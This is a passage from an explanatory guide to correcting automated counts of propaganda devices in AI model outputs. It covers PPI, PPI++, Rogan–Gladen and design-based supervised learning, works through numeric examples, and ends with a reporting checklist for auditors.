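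The interval from the raw flags is the narrowest because it ignores the detector's mistakes. PPI's interval is slightly wider than the one from hand labels alone, so the 20,000 machine labels have not helped. The detector makes 90 mistakes per 1,000 sentences, almost as many as the 100 that contain the device. Correcting for those mistakes adds as much uncertainty as the flags remove.

PPI++ is a refinement that gives the machine labels less weight when they are poor:

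corrected rate = hand-labelled rate + weight × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the hand-labelled sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the detector, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best weight in this example is 0.48, so the estimate is 0.10 + 0.48 × (0.14 − 0.13), or 10.5%. Its interval is as narrow as one from about 1,440 hand labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no labels in large samples. They also prove that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

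For a rare technique, the Rogan–Gladen correction is better than using the hand labels alone only if the detector is extremely accurate. According to a formula from Lee and colleagues, a detector with equal recall and specificity needs about 93% on both when the true rate is 10%, and about 99% when it is 1%. They tested seven LLM judges on a benchmark of people's preferences between chat answers, and none was accurate enough.

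Rogan–Gladen's one advantage is that it allows the device to be more common in the hand-labelled texts than in the audited ones, as long as the detector's error rates are the same in both. PPI needs the two sets to be alike. The detector in the example overstates the rate by three percentage points when the true rate is 10%, but it would understate it by about four at 30%. An auditor who used PPI to correct a count from neutral summaries with hand labels from campaign leaflets would therefore adjust the count in the wrong direction. Hand-labelling a random sample of the audited outputs avoids this problem and the need to assume that error rates carry over from one model to another.

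PPI can correct counts as well as yes-or-no labels. If a detector finds an average of six devices per article in a hand-labelled sample and people find four, the auditor subtracts two from the detector's average on the other articles.

Adding a few hand labels to a large set of machine labels does not correct the machine's mistakes. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested 21 ways of using human labels in studies that rely on machine labelling. Studies using only 100 human labels reported nonexistent effects about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for studies that mixed human and machine labels without a correction.

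### Choosing which texts to label by hand

If 1% of sentences contain a device, a random sample of 1,000 has only about ten examples. An auditor can find more by labelling flagged sentences at a higher rate than unflagged ones. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allows this if the auditor selects sentences at random and knows each one's chance of selection. Every sentence starts with a machine prediction, and each hand-labelled sentence gets a corrected value:

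corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

Suppose the auditor labels one in four flagged sentences and one in fifty unflagged ones, and the prediction is 1 for a flagged sentence and 0 for an unflagged one. If a person rejects a flag, the corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.25, or −3, which cancels three other flagged sentences that nobody checked. If a person finds a device that the detector missed, the value is 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.02, or 50, because that sentence stands for fifty unflagged ones. Individual values look strange, but their average is right over repeated samples, whatever mistakes the detector makes.

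In the full method, a statistical model fitted to other hand-labelled texts makes the prediction, and it can also use information such as a text's length or subject. The auditor can then use the corrected values to test whether a device is more common in responses to charged requests, for example.

Checking for missed cases can take most of the hand labels. If 1% of 20,000 sentences contain the device, a detector with the same error rates as in the PPI example flags 1,460 sentences, 140 of them correctly, and misses 60 cases among the other 18,540. With 1,000 hand labels, the estimate is most precise when about 290 go to flagged sentences and 710 to unflagged ones. The margin of error is then 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.62 for a simple random sample of 1,000 sentences without a detector.

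That margin is unreliable for such a rare device. There is a one-in-ten chance that the 710 unflagged sentences contain no missed cases, in which case an auditor who relied only on that sample would estimate the detector's miss rate as zero. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) studies a related way of choosing texts to label and found that, on a dataset of rare events, the method's intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

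Egami and colleagues tested DSL on existing collections of labelled texts, using 100 hand labels for each. In a collection about misinformation, a language model's labels were 78% accurate, but the raw rate was off by nine percentage points, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 1% of the time. DSL's intervals contained it 96% of the time, and DSL's typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for hand labels alone. In a collection about toxic language, where the model was only 57% accurate, DSL's typical error was 4.9 points, almost the same as the 5.0 for hand labels alone.

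### What an audit should report

Crayton and Fiedler both give checklists for reporting results from automatic scorers. The standard below adapts their advice to propaganda devices and adds a neutral control set and an adjustment for length.

- **Hand labels for each model and device.** The audit should give the number of correct flags, false alarms, missed cases and correct non-flags for each combination, and state how it corrected the count. Large samples are necessary for comparing error rates. Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference between false-positive rates of 20% to 30% takes about 292 device-free texts per group. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for planning a PPI sample.
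- **At least two annotators.** They should work independently and without seeing the flags. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an LLM judge's agreement with an expert had a kappa of only 0.52 on one set of labels, but two experts reached only 0.54 with each other. Without the second expert, the researchers could have blamed the judge for a difficulty that lay mostly in the categories.
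- **A neutral control set.** This should contain plain answers on the same subjects as the audit, including frightening ones, with devices ruled out by hand. It needs to be large. If the detector flags none of 300 device-free sentences, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, and more than half its flags for a device with a true rate of 1% could be wrong.
- **The threshold.** The auditor should choose it before seeing the results, and report it with the version of the detector and any prompt. After a change of threshold, the same hand labels can still be used, but the auditor has to recalculate the error rates.
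- **Rates adjusted for length.** Devices per 100 words or the share of sentences with a device is fairer than a count per answer. The audit should also give the average length of each model's answers.
- **Uncertainty from sampling and labelling.** The interval should cover the choice of outputs and the choice of hand-labelled texts. Sentences from the same draft tend to be alike, so the auditor should calculate the interval by resampling whole drafts. Repeating the analysis with each annotator's labels shows how much the result depends on their judgement. In Crayton's study, changing seven of 600 reference labels would have erased the 2.3-point gap.

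A result from the PPI example, with invented details for the annotators, might read:

> Loaded language appeared in 10.5% of sentences in Model X's neutral summaries (95% interval 8.9% to 12.0%, PPI++). The detector labelled 20,000 sentences at a threshold of 0.90, and two people labelled another 1,000 (kappa 0.61). The detector's recall was 70% and its false-positive rate was 6.7%. Using only one annotator's labels gives 9.6% or 11.8%, depending on the annotator. Summaries averaged 140 words.
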